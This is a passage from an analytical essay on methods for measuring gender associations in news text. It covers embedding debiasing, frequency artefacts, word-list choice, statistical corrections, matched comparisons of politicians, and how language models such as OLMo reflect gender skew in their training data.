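Wevers reports that money words were closer to women in the 1950s, with a score of 0.33, and that television words were closer to men, with −0.36. But he first centred the scores to average zero. If he did this for each theme separately, any theme that moved towards men had to start on the women's side. He seems to have done so, because over the four decades money goes from 0.34 to about −0.39, television goes from −0.36 to about 0.29, and nearly every other theme is just as evenly balanced around zero. The direction of the shifts is still informative, but the starting positions are probably a by-product of the calculation.

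Books show a clearer trend than the Dutch newspapers. Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019) found in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* that the links between men and career and between women and family weakened in English-language books from 1800 to 2000 but did not disappear. They weakened mainly because women became more closely associated with career words and men with family words.

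### Taking gender out of the vectors

If gender is a direction in the embedding, it should be possible to remove it. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this on the Google News vectors.

1. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", did the same for nine other pairs such as "woman" and "man", and calculated the direction that the ten differences had most in common. This is the gender direction.
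2. They decided which words should keep their gender. A list of 218 words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", came from dictionary definitions, and a classifier extended it to 6,449 words out of the 3 million.
3. For every other word, they set the part of the vector that lies along the gender direction to zero, then rescaled the vector to its old length.
4. They adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word, such as "babysit", was equally close to both.

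After the procedure, the share of stereotyped analogies among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%. "He is to doctor as she is to" now produced "physician" instead of "nurse". The vectors did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the gender association remained after debiasing. Words that had leaned towards women were still close to one another in the embeddings, as were words that had leaned towards men, and software could still sort most of them into the right group.

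An invented example with three numbers per word shows how this can happen. The first number is the word's position along the gender direction. The second measures something correlated with gender in the articles, such as whether the word tends to occur in stories about schools and hospitals.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.80, 0.60) |
| receptionist | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.60, 0.80) |
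| captain | (−0.60, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.80, 0.60) |

After the treatment, each of the three words is exactly as close to "she" as to "he". But the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" has barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.96, and the cosine between "nurse" and "captain" is still negative, having risen from −0.54 to −0.28. Anyone who knows that receptionists are mostly women could still guess the gender associated with "nurse" from its neighbours.

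Bolukbasi and colleagues tested for this kind of indirect association by ranking occupations on a scale from "softball" to "football". Before the treatment, "bookkeeper", "receptionist" and "waitress" were among the five occupations closest to "softball". Afterwards, "receptionist" and "waitress" had dropped out of the top five, but "bookkeeper" was still fourth, behind three words for baseball players. They considered the new ranking a promising improvement. They estimated that the gender direction accounted for only 20% of the similarity between "bookkeeper" and "softball", so removing it could not have separated them.

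This also limits what an analyst can conclude from a low WEAT score. The test compares words with a short list of names or pronouns, and in a treated embedding a score based on "he" and "she" can be zero even though the career and family words keep the same neighbours as before. To show that a newspaper does not associate women with family, an analyst would also have to check whether the neighbours of the family words are associated with women.

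## Checking that a measured association is not an artefact

Embeddings and word counts can both show a link between a word and men or women that journalists did not create. The cause may be how common the word is, which words the analyst chose, coverage of one famous person, chance, or how bias is defined. Analysts can check for each of these.

### Word frequency

A word's vector reflects how common the word is as well as how people use it. Very common words tend to have similar vectors even if they have little to do with one another. In English Wikipedia "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, so common words of all kinds can end up closer to "he" than to "she".

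In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) scored each word by its average cosine similarity to eight female words minus its average similarity to eight male words. In the Google News vectors, the 100 most common words leaned clearly towards men. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text, roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned towards men and rarer words towards women.

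This pattern could have been a real feature of the texts. To test this, the team randomly shuffled the words of Wikipedia and trained new embeddings on the result, repeating this five times. Shuffling keeps the frequency of every word but destroys its context, so a sound measure should find no gender association. Common words still leaned towards men, strongly so for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. In the GloVe embeddings, rare words still leaned towards women.

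A companion paper, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), shows how far word frequency can change a result. The team deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until the word occurred a million times, then 100,000 times, then 10,000 times, while "she" stayed above three million. Because the deletions were random, the remaining sentences described men as before. But when "he" was rare enough, GloVe scored "war" and "battle" as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". GloVe was the worst affected of the three programs tested, but in scrambled text similarity depended on frequency under all 78 combinations of programs and settings.

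This could affect the career and family results in two ways. First, if a newspaper prints men's names more often than women's, and career words more often than family words ("business" is presumably more common than "cousins"), frequency alone would move men's names towards career words. Some of the high WEAT score for Google News may come from this effect. Second, when women's share of the news rises over the decades, "she" becomes more common, and common words could drift towards women even if journalists described women as before.

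Caliskan and colleagues (2022) found that in GloVe vectors trained on web text, 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words were closer to men than to women, compared with 65% of the top 10,000 and 55% of the top 100,000. They see this as direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English. But scrambled text also produces a male lean that grows with word frequency, so the percentages can't be used to tell a masculine default from an artefact. When Valentini's team measured the unscrambled Wikipedia text with PMI instead of embeddings, no frequency band leaned strongly towards men or women, which suggests that much of the lean is an artefact.

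The team had proposed this PMI measure earlier, in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021). A word's score is its PMI with female words minus its PMI with male words. The word's own frequency cancels out, so the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the word's share of the words near female words and its share of those near male words. "Nurse" scores 1.32 in Wikipedia, which means its share is 3.7 times as large near female words. Scores for occupations had a correlation of 0.69 with women's share of those jobs in the United States, against 0.71 for each of two embeddings, so the simpler method did almost as well.

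PMI still showed a slight bias towards men in scrambled text, and its scores for rare words are noisy. It also does not account for synonyms, so a list for "career" has to include "careers", "profession" and any other relevant term.

If word frequency is producing the association, a graph of scores against frequency will usually show a slope. The surest check is to scramble the corpus, repeat the measurement and see how much of the association remains. An analyst can also choose male and female words of similar average frequency, or copy documents at random until the two groups balance, though balancing every word on a long list is difficult.

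### The choice of word list

Seed words are the hand-chosen words that stand for a concept in a measurement. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists of them from 18 widely cited papers on bias. Seven of these papers reused lists from earlier bias research.

Two of the lists could each represent family and home. The family list in the WEAT career test contains "home", "parents", "children", "family", "cousins", "marriage", "wedding" and "relatives". The text-analysis tool Empath has a 41-word list for domestic work that includes "home", "family", "kitchen" and "laundry", but also "mom", "mum", "nanny" and "housekeeper".

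The counts below are an invented example. They assume equal amounts of text about women and men, and cover four words from each list.

| Word | Near women | Near men | WEAT family list | Domestic work list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | 20 | 30 | yes | yes |
| family | 30 | 30 | yes | yes |
| parents | 15 | 15 | yes | |
| wedding | 10 | 10 | yes | |
| mom | 20 | 3 | | yes |
| nanny | 5 | 1 | | yes |

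The four words from the WEAT list occur 75 times near women and 85 times near men, so family appears slightly more associated with men. The four from the domestic work list occur 75 times near women and 64 times near men, so family in the same newspaper appears more associated with women. "Mom" and "nanny" cause the reversal. "Mom" refers to a woman by definition, so its association with women reveals little about the journalists. The domestic work list also includes "job", which many analysts would put on a career list.

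Antoniak and Mimno found similar differences in real text. They took six published lists of female words and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words, such as "jail" and "poverty", in embeddings of book reviews. The results were consistent across lists for reviews of romance novels but varied widely for reviews of history and biography. A scholar comparing how negatively the two genres portray women could reach different conclusions with different lists. The results also varied across lists in the Google News vectors.

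One test measures how far apart two word lists lie in an embedding, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an embedding of Wikipedia articles, the standard career and family lists scored 0.93. Two lists meant to represent black and white Americans' surnames scored 0.05, because they share almost all their names. The 0.93 is reassuring, but it shows only that the career and family lists are distinct, and a family list padded with "mom" and "mum" might score just as well.

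Anyone can check a word list by reading it and removing words that are gendered by definition. The analyst should then repeat the measurement with each remaining word left out in turn, and with a second list for the same concept. If the result depends on one word, it is evidence about that word and not about the concept as a whole.

### One famous person

Antoniak and Mimno also trained embeddings on 8,888 New York Times articles from April to June 2016. The five words furthest towards the male end of the gender direction were "his", "himself", "Syndergaard", "baseball" and "pitching". Noah Syndergaard was then a pitcher for the New York Mets. The ranking of "pitching" may reflect coverage of a few players' seasons more than any general view of men.

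A word's association with women can come from a single well-known woman. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* (Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2022) analysed about 10 million comments from 2018 and 2019, using a parser to collect the words describing each politician and then ranking the words by PMI with women. "Somalian" ranked third because of Ilhan Omar, a member of Congress who was born in Somalia, and "Cherokee" ranked fourth because of Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose claims of Cherokee ancestry had drawn criticism.

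Marjanovic and colleagues solved this by counting politicians instead of uses of the word. In their version, called entity-based PMI, each politician counts once for a word, however many comments use it about them:

> PMIₑ(word, women) = ln [ women described with the word ÷ (politicians described with the word × women's share of all politicians) ]

Suppose that 1,000 comments call Omar "Somalian", and a few dozen others use the word about two other women and 13 men. Nearly all the uses are about women. Counted by person, however, women are 3 of the 16 politicians described this way, or 19%, which is also women's share of the politicians in the data. The ratio of these two shares is therefore about 1, its logarithm is about 0, and the word has no gender association.

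On the real data, this removed "Somalian" and "Cherokee" from the top ten for women. "Pantsuit" rose from sixth place to second, and "chairwoman", "matriarch" and "facelift" joined the list. The remaining words are better evidence of how commenters treat women in politics, because each describes several women.

Counting by person gives a president and a local councillor equal weight, although readers see far more about the president. Famous people still add to the counts for more words than obscure people do, because a politician with a million comments will have attracted almost every common word at least once. The method also relies on identifying people correctly, and in a test on 100 comments the software found the right female politician only half the time.

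News coverage has the same problem because it also concentrates on a few people. Angela Merkel was chancellor from 2005 to 2021, so words about the chancellery could easily seem associated with women in a German newspaper from those years. The *taz* pipeline groups names only within each article, so a president who appears in fifty articles probably counts as fifty men, and the link between "Präsident" and men could come from a handful of heads of state. An analyst who can't link names across articles can still remove the ten most frequently mentioned people and see which associations remain.

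### Small samples and repeated runs

Some associations appear by chance because there is too little text. Suppose "career" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words about women and 45 times in 10,000 words about men, a ratio of 0.67. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √(1/30 + 1/45) = 0.24. Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm and converting back to ratios gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 1.06. The interval includes 1, so the text is compatible with no difference. One advantage of the PMI measure is that it allows this calculation, whereas cosines between vectors have no comparable formula.

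Embeddings are also unstable because training involves random choices, such as the starting numbers. A second run on the same text therefore gives slightly different vectors. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, measured the effect on six collections, including a year each of New York Times sports and music articles. For each collection and each of four algorithms, they trained 50 models in each of three ways:

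- **Fixed:** the same documents in the same order, so that any variation comes from the algorithm.
- **Shuffled:** the same documents in a different order each time.
- **Bootstrap:** a random sample of the documents, drawn with replacement, so that some documents appear twice and others not at all.

Changing the order of the documents made little difference, but changing which documents were included made much more, and smaller collections varied more than larger ones. In one collection of court opinions, the ten words closest to "abortion" concerned dates, viability and surgery in one run, and jails, visits and pain in another. A reader who saw only one of these lists could find a persuasive explanation for it. One newspaper's articles from a single year may be few enough to cause the same problem in an embedding trained on them.

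Antoniak and Mimno advise averaging the cosines over about 20 bootstrap samples. The spread across the samples shows which differences are too small to trust. A simpler check is to retrain the embedding and measure stability, which *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) defines as the percentage of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings share. If retraining changes half the neighbours of "career", a small difference between its cosines with "he" and "she" is weak evidence of a gender association.

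Testing many words at once produces false findings even with plenty of text. The Bonferroni correction, which Chang and McKeown applied to the celebrity articles, prevents this but also rejects many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Valentini, Rosati and colleagues used, is less strict. It aims to keep false findings to 5% of the words that pass, on average. The analyst sorts the words by p-value and gives each a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of words, times 5%. The last word within its limit passes, along with every word above it. Here are five invented results:

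| Word | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| office | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| children | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| home | 0.020 | 0.03 |
| salary | 0.041 | 0.04 |
| wedding | 0.300 | 0.05 |

Four words pass the significance test without a correction for multiple testing, three with Benjamini–Hochberg, and two with Bonferroni, which sets the p-value limit at 0.01 for every word.

A word that fails a significance test may still have a gender association. When Valentini, Rosati and colleagues tested occupations in an embedding by shuffling the lists of male and female words, only two occupations passed. When they tested the word counts directly, most passed. They argue that short lists give the shuffling test too little power to detect real differences. The count-based test probably finds too many associations because, like the log-odds ratio, it treats every use of a word as independent evidence.

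### The definition of gender bias

Some studies ask people or language models to label articles as biased instead of counting. These labels depend on the definition of bias that the labellers receive. In an experiment by Wessel and colleagues, the definition affected ratings by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more than ratings by people.

The definitions differ in what they lead a reader to notice. One example in the study is a story about a merger that describes a chief executive as a mother of three who still finds time to stay fit. This is clearly bias under the definition about irrelevant personal details, but it could pass under the definition about visibility because a woman is the main actor. A study of how news links women with family would therefore miss much of its subject if it used the visibility definition. Adding explanation and examples to a definition had no measurable effect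 on people's gender ratings, so longer instructions won't fix a poorly chosen concept.

Wessel and colleagues suggest that people apply their own broad idea of bias whatever definition they are given, while models follow the definition's wording more literally. The models' literal reading can help a researcher who wants to measure one precise thing, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether ordinary readers would find an article biased.

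Ratings that stay stable when the definition changes aren't necessarily good. The gender ratings from Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's small open model, changed by just 0.06 points between definitions, but only because the model rated almost every article close to 1, the lowest score. All four models in the study also reported nearly the same confidence throughout, so their confidence can't be used to identify ratings that depend on the definition.

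Comparing two models is also a poor test, because they can agree with each other while both differ from human readers. Across the kinds of bias in the study, ratings from GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 with each other, but correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Part of this gap arises because people's gender ratings hardly agreed with one another, and no model can closely match ratings that are mostly noise. Newer models may behave differently from the four in the study.

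Researchers who use a language model to label articles should publish the exact definition and prompt, and repeat the labelling with at least one different concept of gender bias, as Wessel and colleagues recommend. Having several people label the same sample of articles would also help, because it would show how much agreement is possible before anyone judges the model against that level.

### A checklist for published results

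Most of these questions can be answered in a few minutes from the paper and its appendix. If a paper leaves one unanswered, its result may still be right, but readers can't rule out the artefact that question checks for.

1. **Frequency:** Do the "male" words tend to be common and the "female" words rare? Did the researchers test scrambled text or use a measure based on counts?
2. **Word lists:** Does the paper print them in full? Do they include words such as "mom" that are gendered by definition, and does a second list give the same result?
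3. **People:** How many different men and women does each word describe? Does the association survive without the most famous ones?
4. **Sample size:** How many times does the word occur with each gender, and does the confidence interval for the ratio include 1?
5. **Repeated runs:** For embeddings, did the researchers train more than one model and report how much the results varied?
6. **Number of tests:** How many words did they test, and did they correct for it?
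7. **Labels:** Who or what decided that an article was biased, using which definition, and how well did people agree when they used the same one?

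## Comparing men and women in the same job

A gender association can pass all seven of these checks and still only reflect reality, as defenders of the press argue. If most ministers, chief executives and footballers are men, an accurate newspaper will print "minister", "profit" and "captain" near mentions of men more often than near mentions of women.

Men do run most of the largest listed companies in Europe, the UK and the US. Women run 9.2% of them, according to *Underconfident and overambitious* (2025), by the executive recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates. But the news may still exaggerate the gap, as it did with Denmark's natural scientists, and journalists may write differently about a man and a woman in the same job.

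Newspapers also choose how much space to give each topic, such as football or nursing. *Gender Gaps and Stereotypes in the Long Run*, a study of the French newspaper *Le Monde* by De Courson, Richard and Bastin, summarizes research on how journalists came to treat the subjects that mainly involve men, such as politics and international affairs, as the most newsworthy.

### Job associations and employment figures

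Garg and colleagues tested how closely the Google News embedding matches the labour market. They gave each occupation a gender score, which was the difference between its vector's distance from the average vector of a list of words for men and its distance from the average for words for women. They compared these scores with women's share of US workers in each occupation in 2015, on a logarithmic scale. The two were clearly related (r² = 0.46), and occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero.

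Garg and colleagues take this to mean that the embedding reflects the size of each imbalance as well as its direction. But a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Suppose women are 30%, 50% and 70% of the workers in three jobs, and 10%, 50% and 90% of the people a newspaper mentions in those jobs. The correlation is 1 and the evenly split job shows no bias, yet the newspaper doubles the imbalance in the other two. Embedding scores aren't percentages, so they can't show whether the news exaggerates imbalances in this way.

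A second test is evidence that news does not simply mirror employment. Garg and colleagues added Bolukbasi and colleagues' crowdworker ratings of how stereotyped each job was. The ratings alone explained 66% of the variation in the embedding scores, and women's share of workers alone explained 41%. With both in the same regression, only the ratings predicted the scores. If two jobs employ equal proportions of women, the embedding tends to place the one with the more feminine image closer to the words for women.

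This is decent evidence that the embedding reflects more than employment figures, but it doesn't show that journalists stereotype. The 2015 US figures are a rough match for Google News, which pools articles from a longer period, and a regression tends to give a rough measure less weight when it also includes a better one. Newspapers also write mostly about the best-known people in an occupation. If most cooks are women but most celebrity chefs are men, both the news and the crowdworkers' ratings could lean towards men without any journalist describing a female chef unfairly.

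### Irish ministers with the same portfolio

Researchers can test whether news coverage treats men and women differently by comparing those who do the same job. In *Uncovering Gender Bias in Media Coverage of Politicians with Machine Learning*, Susan Leavy did this for Irish cabinet ministers between 1997 and 2011. Leavy matched five women with 16 men who had held the same portfolios at other times in the period, and collected the 47,981 articles that three leading newspapers published about them while they held those posts.

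Leavy removed pronouns and other obvious clues to gender, then trained software to guess from the remaining words whether an article featured a male or a female minister. If journalists wrote about both in the same way, the software should do little better than chance, which was about 50%. It was right about 75% of the time using all the remaining words, and 51% to 58% of the time using only verbs. Leavy then took the words the software relied on most and read them in context.

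The 75% probably overstates the difference in treatment. Mary Harney accounts for 15,055 of the 26,542 articles about women, or 57%, so the software could do well by learning which stories involved her. Leavy also split the articles at random, so reports on the same event could appear in both the training and test sets.

Leavy's result for "family" depends on the denominator. Per year in office, the word appeared 2.5 times as often in articles about female ministers. But the newspapers also mentioned female ministers 2.5 times as often per year in office, so "family" was about equally common per article. When Leavy counted only references to a minister's own family, the men had more per year, possibly because more of the men were married and had children.

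References to spouses followed a different pattern, and the size of the gap in these references depends on the denominator. The first three rows are Leavy's, and the last two use article counts from the same study.

| | Husbands of female ministers | Wives of male ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 48 | 27 |
| Ministers' years in office | 38.6 | 84.1 |
| Mentions per year in office | 1.2 | 0.3 |
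| Articles | 26,542 | 21,439 |
| Mentions per 1,000 articles | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Per year in office, the newspapers mentioned ministers' husbands four times as often as ministers' wives. Per article, the ratio is 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.3, so the difference could be due to chance. If fewer of the women than the men were married, the gap per married minister would be wider. Articles often placed wives at home or described them as attractive or emotional, while husbands appeared as partners in joint decisions.

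"Childcare" is better evidence, because time in office does not explain the difference between male and female ministers. Of its 83 occurrences, 71 were in connection with female ministers, nearly five times as many per article as for male ministers, although men had held the relevant portfolios for longer. The software linked "children" to male ministers, but the word mostly occurred in stories about health and welfare policy, and the rates were almost equal once Leavy allowed for the time each gender had spent running the health department.

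Not every stereotype appeared. Adjectives about personal appearance were notably absent from the words linked to female ministers.

Matching by portfolio also doesn't account for seniority. Harney was deputy prime minister for most of the period and led a party in the governing coalition, which would attract coverage whatever her gender. The other four women averaged at most 1.9 times as many articles a year as the men, compared with 2.7 times when she is included. The 1.9 figure assumes she held office for all 15 years.

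### Larger studies of politicians

Five women are too few to generalize from. Van der Pas and Aaldering's *Gender Differences in Political Media Coverage* combined 86 studies covering more than 20,000 politicians. Women and men received nearly the same amount of coverage in majoritarian electoral systems, but women received less in proportional systems. Ireland's system is proportional, so its heavily covered female ministers are an exception.

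The best recent comparison is *The Media Returns to Political Power* (Lippmann and Montalbo, 2026), which followed 215 people who first became ministers in France between 1997 and 2017, about 37% of them women. It compared them with members of parliament who had received similar coverage but never joined a government, using articles from one year before each appointment to five years after it. Lippmann and Montalbo labelled the resulting 489,283 articles from *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro* and *Libération* with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI.

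Before appointment, female politicians were about 20 percentage points less likely than men with similar careers and experience to appear in these newspapers in a given month. After appointment the gap disappeared. Lippmann and Montalbo also found no difference between male and female ministers in the tone of the coverage or in how it presented their competence and leadership. Just after appointment, however, articles were more likely to mention a woman's appearance, clothing or family than a man's, though this difference faded over time.

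The finding on family is more reliable than the finding of no difference on competence. In a hand check of 200 articles, the model was right about 93% of mentions of family and 95% of mentions of appearance, but only 78% of mentions of competence, and such errors can hide a real gap. Only 1–2% of articles overall mention family or physical characteristics, so even if the rate doubled for women, nearly all articles about a female minister would still mention neither.

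Shor, van de Rijt and Fotouhi (2019), in *A Large-Scale Test of Gender Bias in the Media*, added a control for public interest in each person, measured by web searches. They compared more than 20,000 successful people with others of similar age in the same line of work. The women attracted more interest than the men but received less news coverage.

The appendix pairs female and male US senators by age and by views of their Wikipedia pages. These are the first five pairs:

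| Woman | Newspaper mentions | Man | Newspaper mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 2,560,628 | Al Gore | 551,280 |
| Barbara Boxer | 124,257 | Norm Coleman | 169,706 |
| Susan Collins | 107,616 | Lindsey Graham | 145,507 |
| Olympia Snowe | 90,274 | Trent Lott | 121,825 |
| Kay Hutchison | 78,760 | Judd Gregg | 87,122 |

The man has more mentions in four of the five pairs, by 11% to 37%. Together, though, the women have 2.8 times as many mentions as the men, entirely because of Clinton. Matching on public interest is also flawed, because people look up politicians they have read about. If newspapers neglect a female senator, fewer people will visit her page, and the method will pair her with a more obscure man. The true gap could then be larger than the measured one.

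In *Do Women Write More About Women?*, Andrich, Bachl and Domahidi examined 513,539 articles about members of Congress and the cabinet that 17 US outlets published between 2010 and 2020. Women were 20% of the politicians but received about 14% of the mentions. These counts don't adjust for office, so much of the shortfall could come from presidents, all of whom were men.

Andrich and colleagues mainly asked whether female reporters write more about female politicians, and found that they do, but only slightly. A woman was the most-mentioned politician in 14.1% of articles by female reporters and 11.8% of articles by male reporters. So at least in US politics, the reporter's gender can explain only a small part of the differences in coverage. They also cite an earlier study of theirs as evidence that portrayals have shifted towards emphasizing female politicians' leadership qualities, which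 would fit the French result on competence and leadership.

Women can appear in the news as often as men in the same job and still be presented differently. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (Dietrich, Ko and Shiran, 2026) used facial recognition to study CNN and Fox News broadcasts from 2011 to 2021. Congresswomen appeared more often than their share of seats would predict, but they were disproportionately shown in split screen, usually opposite a male colleague. In an experiment with still images, the split screen lowered viewers' ratings of a congresswoman's competence but not a congressman's. The effect disappeared when viewers watched video. The study covers television, but websites often illustrate their reports with similar stills.

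### Executives and tennis players

The evidence on executives is thinner. Russell Reynolds Associates analyzed more than 20,000 articles about almost 750 chief executives. According to HRreview's *Women CEOs branded 'too ambitious' yet 'lacking ambition'*, women received 1.7 times as much coverage as men when they left the job, and 28% of the stories about their departures were negative, against 18% for men. If women are 9% of the sample, it includes only about 70 women, and not all of them will have left. Dismissals also get more negative coverage than retirements, so the comparison needs to control for the reason for leaving as well as the job.

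Shor, van de Rijt and Kulkarni (2022), in *Women who break the glass ceiling get a "paper cut"*, propose that coverage of women becomes more negative as they become more famous. They compared people in the same profession and rank, using sentiment scores from 1,323 newspapers. The French ministers don't fit that pattern. Appointment made them much more visible, but the tone of their coverage showed no gender gap.

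Tennis comes close to a natural experiment because men and women play the same game at the same tournaments and have comparable rankings. *Tie-breaker* (2016) used a language model of talk about the game to measure how closely reporters' press conference questions kept to the game. *Investigating Cross-Linguistic Gender Bias in Hindi-English Across Domains* (2021) reports that this study covered 167 men and 143 women and found that reporters asked highly ranked men more questions about the game than they asked highly ranked women. The study measured questions rather than articles, but the questions limit which answers reporters can quote.

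### Splitting the articles by topic

Many studies have no job titles to match on, so analysts compare men and women within the same topic. For example, two invented newspapers, the *Courier* and the *Gazette*, each mention men 1,000 times and women 500 times. In both, the word "decision" appears near 17% of the mentions of men and 11% of the mentions of women.

| "Decision" near mentions of | *Courier*, men | *Courier*, women | *Gazette*, men | *Gazette*, women |
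|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 130 of 500 (26%) | 40 of 250 (16%) |
| Culture | 10 of 200 (5%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | 15 of 250 (6%) |
| All articles | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 55 of 500 (11%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 55 of 500 (11%) |

In the *Courier*, the gap disappears when men and women are compared within the same topic. "Decision" is a common word in politics stories, where 80% of the men appear but only 40% of the women. In the *Gazette*, men and women appear in the same mix of topics, so topic doesn't explain the gap, which remains within both topics. An editor at the *Courier* would have to look at which stories include women, and an editor at the *Gazette* at how reporters write about them.

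Habereder, Kneib and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News*, sorted the Canadian articles from the Gender Gap Tracker from 2019 to 2024 by topic, year and the region of the world they covered. A statistical model then grouped the combinations with similar shares of quotations from women. The average share was 31% in the highest group, where health and culture stories were the most common; 25% in the main group, which held 84% of the combinations; and 19% in a very small group concentrated in sport and transport. Topic affected the share more than region did, but women's share was well below half in every group. The mix of topics therefore can't explain the shortage of women, though the people available to quote on each topic might.

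### When a control hides the bias

Splitting by topic made the *Courier* look fair, but it only tests whether reporters use "decision" differently for the men and women already in their stories. Women are 20% of the people in its politics coverage. If they hold 40% of the seats in the parliament it covers, the *Courier* has left out many of the women who make decisions, and this comparison can't detect that.

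The effect of controlling for topic depends on what determines the topic. When an event such as an earthquake or an election puts a subject in the news, controlling for it removes a difference that journalists did not create. But it removes some of the bias if editors choose the subject, or choose it partly because of who is involved. De Courson and colleagues describe how *Le Monde* added sections and supplements partly to attract a more diverse readership, particularly in terms of gender, so its mix of topics reflected decisions about readers as well as events.

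Comparing articles within each topic can also hide bias if software infers the topics from the articles' words. In Leavy's study, male ministers were associated with "household", mostly in stories about the economy, and female ministers with "family". Suppose a man and a woman announce the same benefit, and reporters write about "households" in his case and "families" in hers. The software might file his story under economics and hers under family life. A comparison within each topic would then find no difference, because the biased wording determined which articles were compared. Labels that don't depend on the wording, such as the minister's portfolio or the bill under discussion, avoid this problem.

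Controlling for occupation can hide bias in a similar way. Lippmann and Montalbo cite evidence that politicians who get more press coverage go on to have better careers. If so, the 20-point gap in coverage before appointment may be one reason fewer women become ministers. A study that compares only sitting ministers would miss this effect because it leaves out women whose careers stalled for lack of coverage.

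## Testing whether language models learn the associations from news

Language models usually train on some news and much other text. A model could learn from newspapers to associate men with work or women with home, but the other text makes these associations harder to trace to news than those in the Google News embedding, which was trained only on news articles.

There is good evidence that language models learn gender associations from their training text, but only thin evidence that the news in that text contributes to them. Comparing a finished model with its training text is the weakest test of either claim. Changing the text and retraining the model is a much stronger test, because only the text differs between the two models.

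### Comparing a model with its training text

Most companies that build language models keep their training text secret. OLMo is an open model whose developers released its training text, a corpus called Dolma. Dolma has about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and most of it is not news. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared Dolma with OLMo 7B, which has about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

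1. **Training text.** For each of 220 occupations, they took a sample of 100,000 documents from Dolma. They counted the gendered words, such as "she" or "father", in the sentences that named the occupation.
2. **Model output.** They gave the model 23 sentence openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber". They collected 50 continuations of each opening under four settings, which makes about a million texts.
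3. **Gender.** They labelled a continuation as female if all its gendered words were female, and as male if all were male. They discarded the rest.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male words in Dolma. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's share was lower in Dolma than in the US workforce.

Thaler and colleagues summarize the skew with a stereotype score. With two genders, the score for an occupation is simply the distance between women's share and one half:

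> score = | women's share − 0.5 |

"Homemaker" scores 0.35, an occupation with equal numbers scores 0, and the maximum is 0.5. They then average the scores over all the occupations.

| | Average stereotype score | Average change in women's share from Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma (training text) | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B (base model) | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

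The base model's output is more skewed by gender than its training text, Dolma, an effect researchers call amplification. The average occupation is 25 percentage points from an even split between men and women in Dolma and 35 points in the output. From Dolma to the output, women's share rose in only one of the 22 occupational sectors, cleaning, which includes "homemaker" and "housekeeper".

Some of this amplification may come from the counting, because Thaler and colleagues discarded continuations that mention both genders. Suppose 25% of the characters in the training text are women and a model reproduces that share exactly. In texts with two characters, both are men 56% of the time and both are women 6% of the time, and the count excludes the remaining 38%, which are mixed. Texts about women then make up 10% of the two-character texts counted, even though the model added no bias. If half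 the texts had one character and half had two, women's measured share would be 19%, six points below their actual share.

The other two models are instruction-tuned versions of the base model. OLMo 7B SFT was trained further on example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct also learned from pairs of answers labelled as better and worse. The Instruct model's average score is the same as Dolma's, but it over-represents women in most occupations. The score ignores direction, so an occupation that is 75% women scores the same as one that is 25% women. In management occupations, women's share was about 20% in Dolma, 15% in the base model's output and 65% in the Instruct model's.

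However, the occupations still ranked in much the same order by women's share. The Instruct model raised that share by 52 points in the sciences and 51 in engineering, but by only 10 in construction and 7 in repair work. Thaler and colleagues also had to prompt the models differently, so some of the change may come from the prompts. The base model completed sentences, while the tuned models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber".

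The scores for whole sectors can be misleading, because opposite leanings within a sector seem to cancel out. Cleaning scores only 0.02 in Dolma, although one of its four occupations, "homemaker", scores 0.35.

Women's share in the base model's output correlated strongly with their share in Dolma under every prompt and setting. This is good evidence that a base model's output resembles its training text, but it can't show which documents mattered. Nurses are mostly women in hospitals, and also in newspapers, novels and web forums, so any of these kinds of text could have produced the same correlation.

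Thaler and colleagues studied jobs, which cover only half of the claim that news links men with work and women with home. *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied 62 places, of which 19 were private, such as the kitchen and the garage, and 43 were public. In C4, a large corpus of general web text, female words occurred disproportionately with the private places, after the researchers corrected for how common each gender's words are.

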